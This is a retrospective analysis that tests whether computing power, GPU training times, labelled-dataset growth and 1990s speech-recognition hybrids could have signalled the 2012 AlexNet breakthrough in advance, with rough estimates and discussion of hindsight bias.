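"More computing power" can mean several things. *Price-performance* is the number of calculations per second per dollar of hardware. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train one system. *Training time* is how long a laboratory has to wait for a given network to train on a machine it can afford. These can change independently. Chips can get cheaper without anyone running larger experiments, and a new kind of chip can shorten training time for one method while doing little for other programs.

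### Price-performance

Under the test, this signal is present if computing power per dollar grew faster in the last five years than in the ten years before that. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), a paper from Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, put the growth in computing power per euro at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or a doubling every 12 to 18 months.

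That estimate is too coarse to test against the threshold. Over the twenty years from 1989 to 2009, the lower figure gives a 10,000-fold gain and the upper one a million-fold gain, and a single range for "recent decades" can't show whether growth sped up at the end. Scoring the signal requires an inflation-adjusted price for each year, preferably from catalogues printed at the time. Without those prices, the signal as defined can't be scored at any cut-off date. The estimate does suggest that growth was fast throughout, so fast growth alone would not have distinguished 2012 from 1989 or 1998.

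General price-performance is also unlikely to be a useful signal, because cheap computers help every method, including the rivals of neural networks. A price series doesn't show which method can turn extra calculations into fewer errors.

### Training compute

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of milestone systems, either by counting the system's operations or by working from the hardware and how long it ran. They expect most estimates to be accurate within a factor of two. From 1952 to 2009, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 onwards, it doubled about every six months.

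Hardly anyone could have seen this warning before AlexNet, though it looks obvious now. The earlier figure rests on 19 systems in 58 years, so a typical five-year window holds only one or two. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the fit to the end of 2011, which added seven systems, the doubling time fell only to 19.6 months. Nobody could have told this fit apart from the fit to 2009, because their 95% intervals overlap heavily, running from 15.6 to 25.0 months for the extended fit and from 16.2 to 31.3 months for the earlier one.

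By a rough calculation, a system on the new trend would use about nine times as much computation after two years as one on the old trend. If the 19 early systems were spread evenly over the period, the quality of the fit implies that they typically lay a factor of about 35 above or below their own trend line, so a handful of systems at nine times the expected level would have looked like ordinary scatter.

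The list of systems also reflects some hindsight. To qualify as a milestone, a system generally needed at least one of more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance over earlier results, or use in a notable setting. A neural network paper from 2010 is more likely to have 1,000 citations because neural networks later succeeded. A list made at the end of 2011 would have been different, probably with more support vector machines, and might have shown no acceleration.

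### Training on graphics cards

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip made for computer games. Drawing a scene requires much the same arithmetic for each of a great many pixels, so the chip does many of these simple calculations at once. An ordinary processor has a few fast, flexible cores that work through a program more or less in order. Neural networks suit GPUs because each unit in a layer computes its own weighted sum independently of the others, so thousands of sums can run in parallel. The backward pass has the same structure.

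Sevilla and colleagues report that in 2005 Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explained the usefulness of GPUs for large machine learning models. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard trained convolutional networks on GPUs in 2006, and Raina, Madhavan and Ng used them in 2009 for the network with 100 million weights. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer also published a fast GPU version of support vector machines in 2008. An outsider at the end of 2009 could therefore have seen that GPUs were useful for machine learning, but would have found it harder to see that they favoured neural networks.

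The Lugano laboratory supplied better evidence. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (March 2010) reports that GPUs trained big, deep networks more than 40 times faster than standard processors. The program performed up to 5 billion weight updates per second, and each network needed more than $10^{15}$ of them. At that rate, $10^{15}$ updates take a little over two days, compared with about three months on a processor 40 times slower. The networks had no convolutional layers, unsupervised pre-training or other refinements. They were trained with backpropagation, "the ancient algorithm" in the paper's words, and still beat every earlier result on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

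A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speed-up of more than 50 times and up to 7.5 billion updates per second. Part of the gain went into training several networks instead of one, each on digits with a different correction for slant or width. The committee of networks again outperformed all published methods.

Handwritten digits are an easy case, though, and neural networks had been good at them since 1989, so results on pictures of objects were more relevant. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on GPUs and reported the best published error rates on two image collections, 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. They also found that deeper networks did better than shallower ones. A sceptic could fairly have doubted that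 an error rate of nearly 20% on CIFAR-10's ten categories was promising for a contest with a thousand.

The speed-ups also call for some caution, because all three papers came from one laboratory, which wrote the GPU programs itself, and "standard microprocessors" is a vague point of comparison. A carefully tuned program for an ordinary processor might have narrowed the gap, but even a 10- or 20-fold speed-up would have equaled several years of normal progress.

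### AlexNet on older machines

The Bell Laboratories digit reader of 1989 can be used to estimate how far out of reach AlexNet was in the two earlier episodes. Both were the same kind of network, and the digit reader took three days to train on a Sun workstation. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections in the network, the number of training examples and the number of passes through them.

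*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the layer sizes from which the connections follow. The second layer, for example, applies 256 detectors at 27 by 27 positions, and each detector has 5 × 5 × 48 weights, which makes about 224 million connections. All eight layers together have about 724 million, against 98,442 in the digit reader. AlexNet had 1.2 million training images, and the Bell Laboratories team had 12,647 digits, including those it kept for testing. If both networks made the same number of passes, the training time on the 1989 workstation would have been

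$$3 \text{ days} \times \frac{724{,}000{,}000}{98{,}442} \times \frac{1{,}200{,}000}{12{,}647} \approx 2.1 \text{ million days}$$

or about 5,700 years.

In 2012, AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs. At the Lugano figure of a 50-fold speedup, two ordinary processors of that year would have needed about 275 days. Training time on ordinary machines therefore fell from 5,700 years in 1989 to nine months in 2012. Speed increased about 49 times per decade, or doubled every 21 months, and the dates in between are calculated from that rate.

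| Date | Ordinary machine | With GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1989 | about 5,700 years | |
| End of 1998 | about 170 years | |
| End of 2009 | about 2.4 years | about 3 weeks |
| End of 2011 | about 1.1 years | about 8 days |
| August 2012 | about 9 months | 5 to 6 days |

These estimates were made for this report, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The 2009 GPU figure uses a speed-up of 40, which the Lugano group had not yet published. Gaming cards were also probably much cheaper than the workstation, so progress per dollar was faster than the table implies. Using the Lugano paper's lower estimate of 100 times per decade, and counting back from 2012, the wait in 1998 would be about 480 years instead of 170.

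Most of the other errors make the early figures too low. AlexNet used a simpler response curve for its units, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which does not flatten out for large inputs. The Toronto team found that networks with this curve trained several times faster than those with the older one, which someone in 1998 would most likely have used. They wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large without the new curve. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each step so that the network cannot depend on particular combinations of units. This roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. The network also did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split it across two cards.

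A smaller network would still have won, however. A version on one GPU, with half as many detectors in each convolutional layer, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher. On the 2010 images that would have meant about 18%, still far below the 25.7% of the best hand-designed system. But halving the computation would only have cut the 170 years to 85, which was still impractical in 1998.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the length of a single run, because researchers had to find the layer sizes, the learning rate and the amount of dropout by trial and error. One machine can complete about 66 runs in a year if each takes five and a half days, but only one if each takes 275 days. A determined group in 2012 might have waited nine months for a network it knew would work, but nobody knew that, and few doctoral students would have risked a year on it.

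At the rate of improvement in the table, ordinary processors would have needed another ten years to match what two GPUs did in 2012, or six to nine years at the faster rate in the Lugano paper. In either case, training AlexNet within a week on ordinary processors would have become affordable only after August 2017, when the last of the five-year windows closes. There were other routes, such as large clusters of processors, so the shift might still have arrived in time. But a forecaster who watched only the general price of computing would have expected it to be years away.

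### Special hardware in the earlier revivals

Earlier neural network revivals also had specialised hardware. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, engineers such as Alspector built chips designed for neural networks, and companies sold "neurocomputers" to run them. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) lists makers of specialised hardware among the hundreds of companies in the AI boom of the 1980s. Much of that boom was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and hardware manufacturers did not keep up with the systems' special requirements.

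If the signal is only that neural networks got faster hardware, it may also have been present in 1989 and perhaps in 1998. That depends on how much faster a neurocomputer trained a network than a workstation of the same price. A few product specifications from the late 1980s could therefore determine whether the signal multiplies the odds of a shift by 2.7 or leaves them unchanged.

Training time gives a more stable answer. On the generous assumption that a neurocomputer was 50 times faster than an ordinary machine, as GPUs later were, training AlexNet would still have taken about 115 years in 1989 and more than three years in 1998. No plausible speed-up from special hardware could have made training practical in the first episode, and in the second it would have allowed only about one attempt every three years. The relative speed-up might have been the same in all three episodes, but only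 in the third was it enough to make training AlexNet practical.

The two kinds of hardware also had different customers. Neurocomputers needed buyers who wanted to run neural networks, so their makers depended on enthusiasm for the field. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, which would have kept improving even if every neural network researcher had given up. GPUs were therefore a better signal, because their progress didn't just reflect optimism about neural networks. An outsider in 2011 could have checked this easily without knowing anything about neural networks.

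The measure fixed in advance for this signal was general price-performance, which gave no usable reading. Training time on a GPU gives a very clear one, but it is attractive partly because everybody knows that AlexNet ran on GPUs. Switching measures after seeing the results is the kind of adjustment the test was supposed to prevent. It is probably fairest to record the original signal as unscored and count GPU training separately, as a signal chosen with hindsight. That signal was weak at the end of 2009 and clear by the end of 2011.

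### Whether any graph gave warning

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his annual newsletter *2019 News*, the independent writer gwern asked why he and nearly everyone else had ignored neural networks for so long. He wrote that he is usually willing to follow a trend line to an unwelcome conclusion, but asked "what graph should I have believed", since he could not remember any performance graphs for neural networks.

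He answers that there was none, and that there could not have been. While computers are weak and datasets small, a researcher can always get better results by building in expert knowledge. The methods that benefit most from this gain least from larger computers, but nobody can see that because nobody can yet run anything large. A general method that learns everything from data comes last in every comparison. It loses funding and talent, which makes its record worse, and the poor record discredits anyone who predicts that it will improve with scale. Meanwhile, hardware keeps getting cheaper. Eventually a single GPU is enough to run many experiments and set records, and the change looks sudden.

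gwern thought that existing supercomputers could have broken the deadlock with convincing demonstrations years before 2012, but only for someone who already knew the right techniques, and finding those took many failed runs that nobody would pay for. The estimates above support this view of the hardware for the late 1990s but not for the 1980s. A machine 10,000 times faster than an ordinary one would have trained AlexNet in about six days in 1998, but would have needed seven months for a single run in 1989.

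He also claimed that better ideas would hardly have changed the date, because even if researchers had invented backpropagation in the 1950s or convolutional networks in the 1970s, they would have had nothing to run them on. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, an online essay, likewise finds no single step that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. It suggests supporting the large organisations that gradually improve shared software and hardware. The advice about software seems right, since the Toronto team had to write its own highly optimised convolution program before the GPUs were of much use.

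Before 2010, the compute used to train notable systems doubled every 21 months, about as fast as ordinary machines improved in the AlexNet example. Both figures are rough, so the close match is partly luck. If the rates were similar, researchers spent roughly the same amount on each notable system for decades, relying on better chips for growth, and nobody paid to find out what a much larger system would do.

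Before hardware became cheap, neural networks looked bad on large photographs but good on small images of digits, so the claim that they looked worst until then is too strong. In 1989 the digit reader was about as good as any alternative, and in the 1990s a bank could buy a system based on it. Better results on small images are what one would expect of a method limited by computing power, so the useful question was how large a problem neural networks could handle and how fast that size was growing.

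Some evidence also appeared in the last years before AlexNet. The Lugano group's 2010 paper concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. The group had only a few results on small images, hardly enough for a graph, but they were evidence that more computing power made neural networks more accurate. gwern's account therefore fits 1998 much better than 2011.

A deeper problem with the argument is that it applies equally well to methods that never succeed. While hardware is expensive, a method that needs scale is hard to distinguish from one that is simply bad. Researchers had also heard the promise before. Toosi and colleagues wrote that early AI researchers expected faster machines and more memory to carry their programs from toy problems to real ones, and that the theory of computational complexity proved them wrong. Those programs searched through combinations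 of steps, and the number of combinations can multiply with every added step, so a computer 100 times faster may get only one or two steps further. The computation needed to train a neural network grows in proportion to its connections and examples, so a computer 100 times faster can train a network 100 times as large. The sceptics of 1989 had good reason to distrust promises about hardware, but that reason did not apply to neural networks. It was still unknown whether larger networks would make fewer mistakes.

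gwern revisited the subject twice. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss, from about 2004, the people who expected hardware to bring the algorithms with it, some of whom had pointed to the 2010s. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* attributes the field's progress almost entirely to hardware and its better use, and describes later papers that had the right idea but lacked the data and computing power to make it work. Both are judgements made after the event, so they cannot count as evidence of what an observer could have known.

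Information public in 1989 was enough to estimate when computers would be fast enough to train a neural network to classify photographs. A network that read digits had taken three days to train. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 times as many pixels as one of the digit images, so the estimate assumes 256 times as many connections. A thousand categories instead of ten might need 100 times as many examples. Training would then take about 210 years at 1989 speeds. If computers doubled in speed every two years, that would fall to one week in about 2016.

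That estimate is surprisingly close, but mostly because two large errors cancel out. AlexNet needed about 27 times as much work as the estimate assumes, which alone would have made the date nine or ten years later, while GPUs made it about eleven years earlier. The choice of one week is also arbitrary, and anyone who draws the trend line today knows where it should end. Every tenfold error in the estimate of the work moves the date by six to seven years, so a forecaster in 1989 could have justified little more than "some time between 2000 and 2030".

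Even so, that range would have been useful. The windows for the two false dawns closed at the end of 1994 and the end of 2003. In 1989 the forecaster could have ruled out the first with some confidence, because training such a network in a week by 1994 would have required a computer about 2,000 times faster than the trend allowed. The second is less certain, because the wait at the end of 2003 would still have been about 20 months, and special hardware might have closed much of that gap. For the 2012 episode, the forecast would have shown only that the experiment was becoming affordable, not how it would turn out.

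## The growth of labelled datasets

Even with a fast enough computer, training AlexNet in 1998 would have required about a million labelled photographs. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that collecting them would have been hugely expensive before Google and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Under the test, the dataset signal is present if the largest public collection of labelled images grew at least tenfold in five years.

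### From postal digits to ImageNet

The digit reader of 1989 used 12,647 images. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) introduced a larger set, MNIST, made from two collections of handwriting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census Bureau employees had written one collection and high-school students the other, and the employees' digits were much easier to read. Training on one collection and testing on the other would have given misleading results, so LeCun's team mixed them. The full set has 60,000 training digits and 60,000 test digits, but the team used only 10,000 of the test digits.

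Collections of photographs stayed small for longer. Fei-Fei Li, who later led the ImageNet project, assembled about 9,000 for Caltech-101 as a doctoral student. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest with its own image set, began in 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) reported that its collection had 100 times as many images as the small sets then in use, including these two, which implies that the small sets had about 32,000 images at most. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives CIFAR-10's size as tens of thousands of images.

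| Date | Collection | Images | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Postal digits | 12,647 | 10 | about 1,300 |
| 1998 | MNIST digits, as used | 70,000 | 10 | 7,000 |
| By 2006 | Caltech-101 | about 9,000 | 101 | about 90 |
| By 2009 | PASCAL VOC | at most about 32,000 | 20 | at most about 1,600 |
| 2009 | CIFAR-10 | tens of thousands | 10 | thousands |
| 2009 | ImageNet at launch | 3.2 million | 5,247 | about 600 |
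| 2010 | ILSVRC subset | 1.4 million | 1,000 | about 1,400 |
| 2012 | Full ImageNet | over 15 million | about 22,000 | about 700 |

The largest dataset in the table was 5.5 times as large in 1998 as in 1989, and 46 times as large in 2009 as in 1998. Most of the second increase came at once, with ImageNet. Nearly all the growth since 1989 came from adding classes, as the ImageNet contest set had about as many images per class as the postal digits of 1989. Extra classes still help a network because they all share its lower layers, so an edge detector learned from photographs of dogs also works on cars.

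On these figures, the signal was present at the end of 2009, but the baseline is uncertain. MNIST was a selection from NIST's collections, and it is quite possible that someone had published more than 320,000 labelled characters by 2004. If so, ImageNet at its launch would fall short of tenfold growth. The result for the end of 2011 is more certain, because ImageNet had about 14 million images by then and only an earlier dataset of more than 1.4 million would change it.

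The signal was absent at the end of 1998. The broadest count, which includes all 120,000 digits of the full MNIST set, falls slightly short, with growth of about 9.5-fold over the nine years since 1989. The end of 1989 cannot be scored without knowing what labelled data was public in 1984.

Tiny Images, which Deng and colleagues compared with ImageNet, had 80 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers sent every noun in a dictionary database to image search engines and kept the results, so perhaps 10% to 25% of the pictures matched their labels. If search results count as labels, Tiny Images was the largest labelled collection, 25 times the size of ImageNet in 2009. The signal would still be present, but it would come from a collection that played no part in the 2012 contest.

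### Building ImageNet

Deng and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy. A husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammals. WordNet has about 80,000 noun meanings, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 images for most of them, or about 50 million in all.

The ImageNet team searched several image search engines for the synonyms of each category. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also added the parent category ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Only about one in ten search results was likely to match its category.

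People then had to check the candidate pictures. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this, according to Understanding AI, and Mechanical Turk reduced the time to two years. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that showed the object. Since workers make mistakes and disagree, several judged each picture.

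The number of votes required depended on the category. The team had at least ten workers vote on each image in a small sample, then used the results to estimate how reliable fewer votes would be for the remaining images. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so images of Burmese cats needed more votes. Independent checkers reviewed 80 randomly chosen categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled.

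The material for labelled datasets came from outside neural network research, much as GPUs did. By 2009 people had uploaded more than 3 billion photographs to Flickr for their own reasons. Li's team was hardly thinking about neural networks when it built ImageNet, so the dataset's growth wasn't a result of optimism about them.

### How researchers received it

Li described much scepticism about the project in her memoir *The Worlds I See* and in a 2024 interview, both of which Understanding AI quotes. In 2007, a few months into the work, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day could make use of so many images. In 2009 the main computer vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper, but only for a poster session.

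Li started the yearly contest partly to attract attention. After entries using hand-designed features won twice with small gains, she began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms and whether her bet had failed.

The test excludes recollections like these, but an outsider could have seen the poster session and the drop from 11 classification teams in 2010 to four in 2011. Anyone who judged ImageNet by this reception would have underestimated it just before the 2012 breakthrough.

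Li also said in the interview that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", which is too strong. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that researchers had widely recognised the shortcomings of small image sets. In language processing, some researchers had been arguing for the importance of data for over a decade.

### The case for data over method

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, objected that researchers were still tuning and comparing their methods on a million words or less when hundreds of billions were available online. Their task was to choose which of several easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a sentence. No manual labelling was needed, because ordinary edited text already contains the right word.

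Banko and Brill collected a billion words and plotted the accuracy of four learning methods as the training text grew. Accuracy kept rising well past the usual training size of a million words, which suggested that researchers might gain more by collecting text than by refining algorithms. One of the methods was a perceptron, the one-layer network of the 1950s. None of the four had hidden layers, so the plot could not show how the networks of the later revivals would respond to more data.

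Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued this more broadly from their experience at Google in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote that memorisation had proved a good policy in speech recognition and machine translation when there was a lot of training data. Pereira (2009) wrote bluntly in a blog post of the same name that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were "extremely elegant theories" and use data instead.

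Halevy and colleagues recommended learning from unlabelled data, which is much more plentiful, and using a nonparametric model, meaning one that grows with the data instead of summarising it in a fixed set of numbers. This advice excited a follower of nonparametric Bayesian statistics, who wrote about it in a post also called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). But AlexNet learned from labelled data and summarised it in 60 million weights, so an observer who accepted the whole argument in 2009 could easily have expected the wrong method to succeed.

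The argument was also older than the third episode. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that three things had changed pattern recognition over the previous decade: cheap fast machines, large databases and powerful learning techniques. Li gave almost the same list in 2024 to explain the 2012 breakthrough: GPUs, ImageNet and neural networks. In 1998 the list described real progress in reading handwriting, but no shift followed in object recognition. The argument's return in 2009 was therefore weak evidence that a breakthrough was near. The size of the databases was better evidence, because large ones had grown from tens of thousands of images to millions.

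### What the count can and cannot predict

More data helps any method that can use it. Deng and colleagues' object recognition experiments did not include a neural network. One method found the most similar pictures in ImageNet and chose the category by a vote among their labels, which worked better with clean images than with raw search results. Another method, which compared hand-designed SIFT descriptors, did substantially better. A reader in 2009 would reasonably have concluded that large datasets were good for hand-designed features. The contest winners of 2010 and 2011 also used hand-designed features, with the same kind of training data as AlexNet.

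Dataset size is therefore better at showing when a large network becomes possible than at showing that it will win. Even 1.2 million images were barely enough for AlexNet. A label that picks one class out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while a label that picks one digit out of ten carries 3.3. LeCun (1989) and his co-workers trained the digit reader on 9,840 images, so a rough calculation gives the label information available for each weight:

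| Network | Training images | Weights | Label bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, 1989 | 9,840 | 2,578 | 12.7 |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1.2 million | 60 million | 0.2 |

AlexNet had far less label information per weight than either earlier network, and it was prone to *overfitting*, or learning the peculiarities of the training images instead of what they have in common. Krizhevsky and colleagues countered this with dropout and by training on shifted and mirrored patches of each picture. They wrote that without the patches they would have had to use much smaller networks. With only tens of thousands of photographs, overfitting would have been far worse, so an observer in 1998 had good reason to expect no shift soon.

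The signal is more useful for ruling out a date than for predicting a winner. Because 1989 is unscored, Laplace's rule gives a likelihood ratio of 2 for a signal that was absent in 1998 and present before the shift. If the signal had been present in 1998, the ratio would fall to 1.

### Private collections

A count of public datasets misses data held by companies, which could change the reading for 1998. LeCun and colleagues first trained the network in their cheque reader on 500,000 images of handwritten and printed characters from "various origins", then on further characters cut from cheques. They did not say who owned the images. The 500,000 images were about eight times the MNIST training set and 40 times the postal digits. Spread evenly over nine years, 40-fold growth is a little under eightfold every five years, but if most of the images were collected after 1993, the signal was present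 in 1998.

Once in use, the cheque reader could have provided much more training data. It read millions of cheques a day, and human operators handled the ones it rejected. The training method needed only an image of a whole cheque and the correct amount, and an operator would have supplied the amount. The banks may never have kept these pairs for training, but an outsider counting public datasets would not have known whether they did.

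In the 2000s, too, far more pictures had been labelled than were public. The ESP game showed two players the same picture, and each independently proposed words until they matched. Players labelled millions of pictures this way, but only 60,000 were public in 2009. Private data mattered less for a contest in which every team received the same training images, though a company that had such data could have learned earlier than everyone else which methods improved with scale.

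### How errors fall as the data grows

Comparing how quickly different methods' errors fall as their training sets grow is more informative than measuring dataset size alone. If two methods are equally accurate on 10,000 images but one improves faster as images are added, a larger dataset favours that one, and an observer can see this before the larger dataset exists.

The theory behind such curves was available in the 1990s. LeCun and colleagues gave an approximate rule for the gap between a system's error on new examples and its error on the training examples:

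$$E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}} = k\left(\frac{h}{P}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ is the capacity of the system (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Ten times as many examples shrink the gap by a factor of 3 to 10. Raising the capacity lowers the training error but widens the gap, so it helps only when there is enough data. A method gains most from a large dataset if raising its capacity keeps helping. Hand-designed features limit this because they discard information.

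LeCun and colleagues used error curves to design their networks. They concluded from these curves that the 1989 type of network, with about 2,600 weights, was too small for MNIST. It misread 1.7% of the test digits, while a version with 17,000 weights misread 1.1% and LeNet-5 0.95%. They also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits and concluded that more data would help. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies reduced its error to 0.8%.

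"Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" plots error against training set size for LeNet-5, but reports results for the support vector machine only at full size. The support vector machine's error was between 1.1% and 1.4% in the standard form and 0.8% in the best variant, which was level with LeNet-5 given an uncertainty of about 0.1 points. These results could not show which of the two would gain more from a million images.

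LeCun and colleagues predicted that neural networks' advantage in speed and memory would grow with the size of databases. A standard support vector machine compares each new image with many stored training examples. It needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, while LeNet-5 needed roughly 400,000. More training data usually means more stored examples to compare, but a trained network takes the same time however many examples it has seen. This was a real reason to expect networks to cope better with large datasets, and it was published 14 years before AlexNet.

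Banko and Brill's plot had the right form, comparing several methods across a wide range of data sizes, but it used text. None of these works compares a convolutional network with hand-designed features on photographs as the training set grows. The images for such a comparison were available from 2010, when the contest began. A full AlexNet training run would have taken an estimated eight days on two GPUs at the end of 2011, so training on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the images would have taken about 15 days, plus the time to find good settings.

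The small one- and two-day runs alone could have given some warning, but they would have been easy to misread. A network that overfits on 1.2 million images would overfit much more on 150,000, and might well have performed worse than hand-designed features. An observer would have had to look at which method was improving faster rather than which was ahead.

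## Speech recognition in the 1990s and from 2009 to 2012

Speech recognition allows a more direct comparison than computing power or dataset size, neither of which shows which method will win. Researchers built neural networks into the same kind of speech recogniser in the early 1990s and again from 2009, and both times they compared the results with the same standard method, the GMM-HMM. Under the test, the signal is present if two independent groups beat that method by a tenth or more on a standard benchmark.

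### How a GMM-HMM recogniser works

A GMM-HMM recogniser combines a Gaussian mixture model of the sounds with a hidden Markov model of their order. It first cuts a recording into overlapping frames about 20 milliseconds long, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers that describe its spectrum.

The hidden Markov model treats each phone (a basic speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun") as a short chain of states, usually three. A pronunciation dictionary joins phones into words, and a language model gives the probability of each sequence of words. To recognise a sentence, the program looks for the words $W$, and the path of states $q_1, q_2, \dots$ through them, that make this product as large as possible:

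$$P(W)\ \prod_t P(q_t \mid q_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid q_t)$$

The language model supplies $P(W)$. The next factor is the probability of staying in a state or leaving it, and $p(x_t \mid q_t)$ measures how well frame $x_t$ fits state $q_t$.

The Gaussian mixtures supply that last factor. Each state has its own set of bell curves, in a space with one dimension for each number in the frame. A frame fits the state well if it lies near the centre of one of them:

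$$p(x \mid q) = \sum_m c_{qm}\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{qm}, \Sigma_{qm})$$

Here $\mu_{qm}$ is the centre of a curve, $\Sigma_{qm}$ its spread and $c_{qm}$ its share of the total. A phone's sound depends on its neighbours, so good recognisers model it separately for each pair of neighbours, as a *triphone*, and let similar triphones share states. Microsoft's baseline system for telephone speech in 2011 had 9,304 shared states with 40 bell curves each, or about 370,000 curves.

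A neural network can take over the job of the mixtures. It receives a frame together with several frames on either side, and it outputs the probability of each state given the sound, $P(q \mid x)$. The search needs the probability the other way round, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}$$

The program divides each output by the frequency of that state in the training data. It does not compute $p(x)$, but this is the same for every state and so does not affect which words it chooses. The dictionary, the language model and the search can stay as they were. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because any change in the error rate comes from the scoring of sounds.

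The network could be expected to do better than Gaussian mixtures because it can benefit from a wide window of similar frames. Gaussian mixtures gain little from such a window, since they work best when the numbers in a frame are nearly independent of one another. However, training the network requires a correct state for every frame, which an existing GMM-HMM has to supply by aligning each recording with its transcript.

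### The hybrids of the 1990s

Researchers began combining neural networks with hidden Markov models around 1990, and *Connectionist Speech Recognition* (Bourlard and Morgan, 1994) is a book about the approach. *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) reported detailed error rates for one such hybrid on Resource Management, a DARPA collection of spoken sentences with a vocabulary of 991 words. The system was trained on 3,990 sentences from 109 speakers and tested on different speakers.

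The network's input was nine frames, or 234 numbers. It had one hidden layer of about 1,000 units, 69 outputs (one for each phone) and just over 300,000 weights. Training took one to two days on a specialised machine with 16 signal processors, which did the main calculations about 100 times faster than the team's workstations.

| Test set | Simple GMM-HMM, 69 phone models | Network, 69 outputs | Full GMM-HMM, over 3,000 models | Network and full GMM-HMM mixed |
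|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 11.0% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| September 1992, first | | 10.9% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| September 1992, second | | 9.5% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

The network almost halved the word error rate compared with a GMM-HMM that also ignored neighbouring phones. Its error rate was higher than the full system's on all three test sets, by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. Combining the two sets of scores gave the best results, cutting the full system's errors by 16 to 24%. When the team removed the grammar that limited which words could follow each other, the combination still cut errors by 13 to 19%.

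Those are large gains for this field. John Platt, a manager at Microsoft Research, said in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Comes of Age* (2013) that a clever new idea typically reduced errors by 2 to 5%. The 1994 hybrid reduced them by several times as much, yet neural networks did not take over speech recognition, let alone computer vision. Anyone who wanted the gain had to build a complete GMM-HMM and then train a network as well, so the network was an addition to the standard method rather than a potential replacement.

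There was some reason for optimism, since the network did nearly as well as a system that, by the team's count, had 35 times as many parameters. The obvious next step was to give the network an output for each triphone model. With 3,000 outputs, it would have had about 3.2 million weights to learn from about four hours of speech, and training at the same speed would have taken roughly 11 to 21 days. These figures are rough calculations from the published sizes, but they may explain why nobody rushed to try it.

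Researchers looked for a cheaper way to take the neighbours into account. One was to split the probability of a phone $c$ in context $d$ into two parts, each small enough for a network to estimate:

$$P(c, d \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\; P(d \mid c, x)$$

In 1994 a team that included David Rumelhart, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, described a hybrid of a neural network and an HMM in *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation in a Hybrid HMM-Neural Net Speech Recognition System*. Dahl, Yu and colleagues wrote in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012) that such hybrids beat the GMM-HMM on some tasks, but only by small amounts.

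At Cambridge, Tony Robinson used recurrent networks, which need no fixed window of frames. *A Recurrent Error Propagation Network Speech Recognition System* (Robinson and Fallside, 1990) trained one on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences labelled phone by phone. *Recurrent Nets for Phone Probability Estimation* (Robinson, 1992) added the first results on Resource Management for speakers the network had not heard before. *Connectionist Acoustic Modelling in the Abbot System* (Cook, Robinson and Christie) tested a recurrent hybrid on a larger vocabulary of 20,000 words, using sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Renals, Hochberg and Robinson described their hybrids as state of the art.

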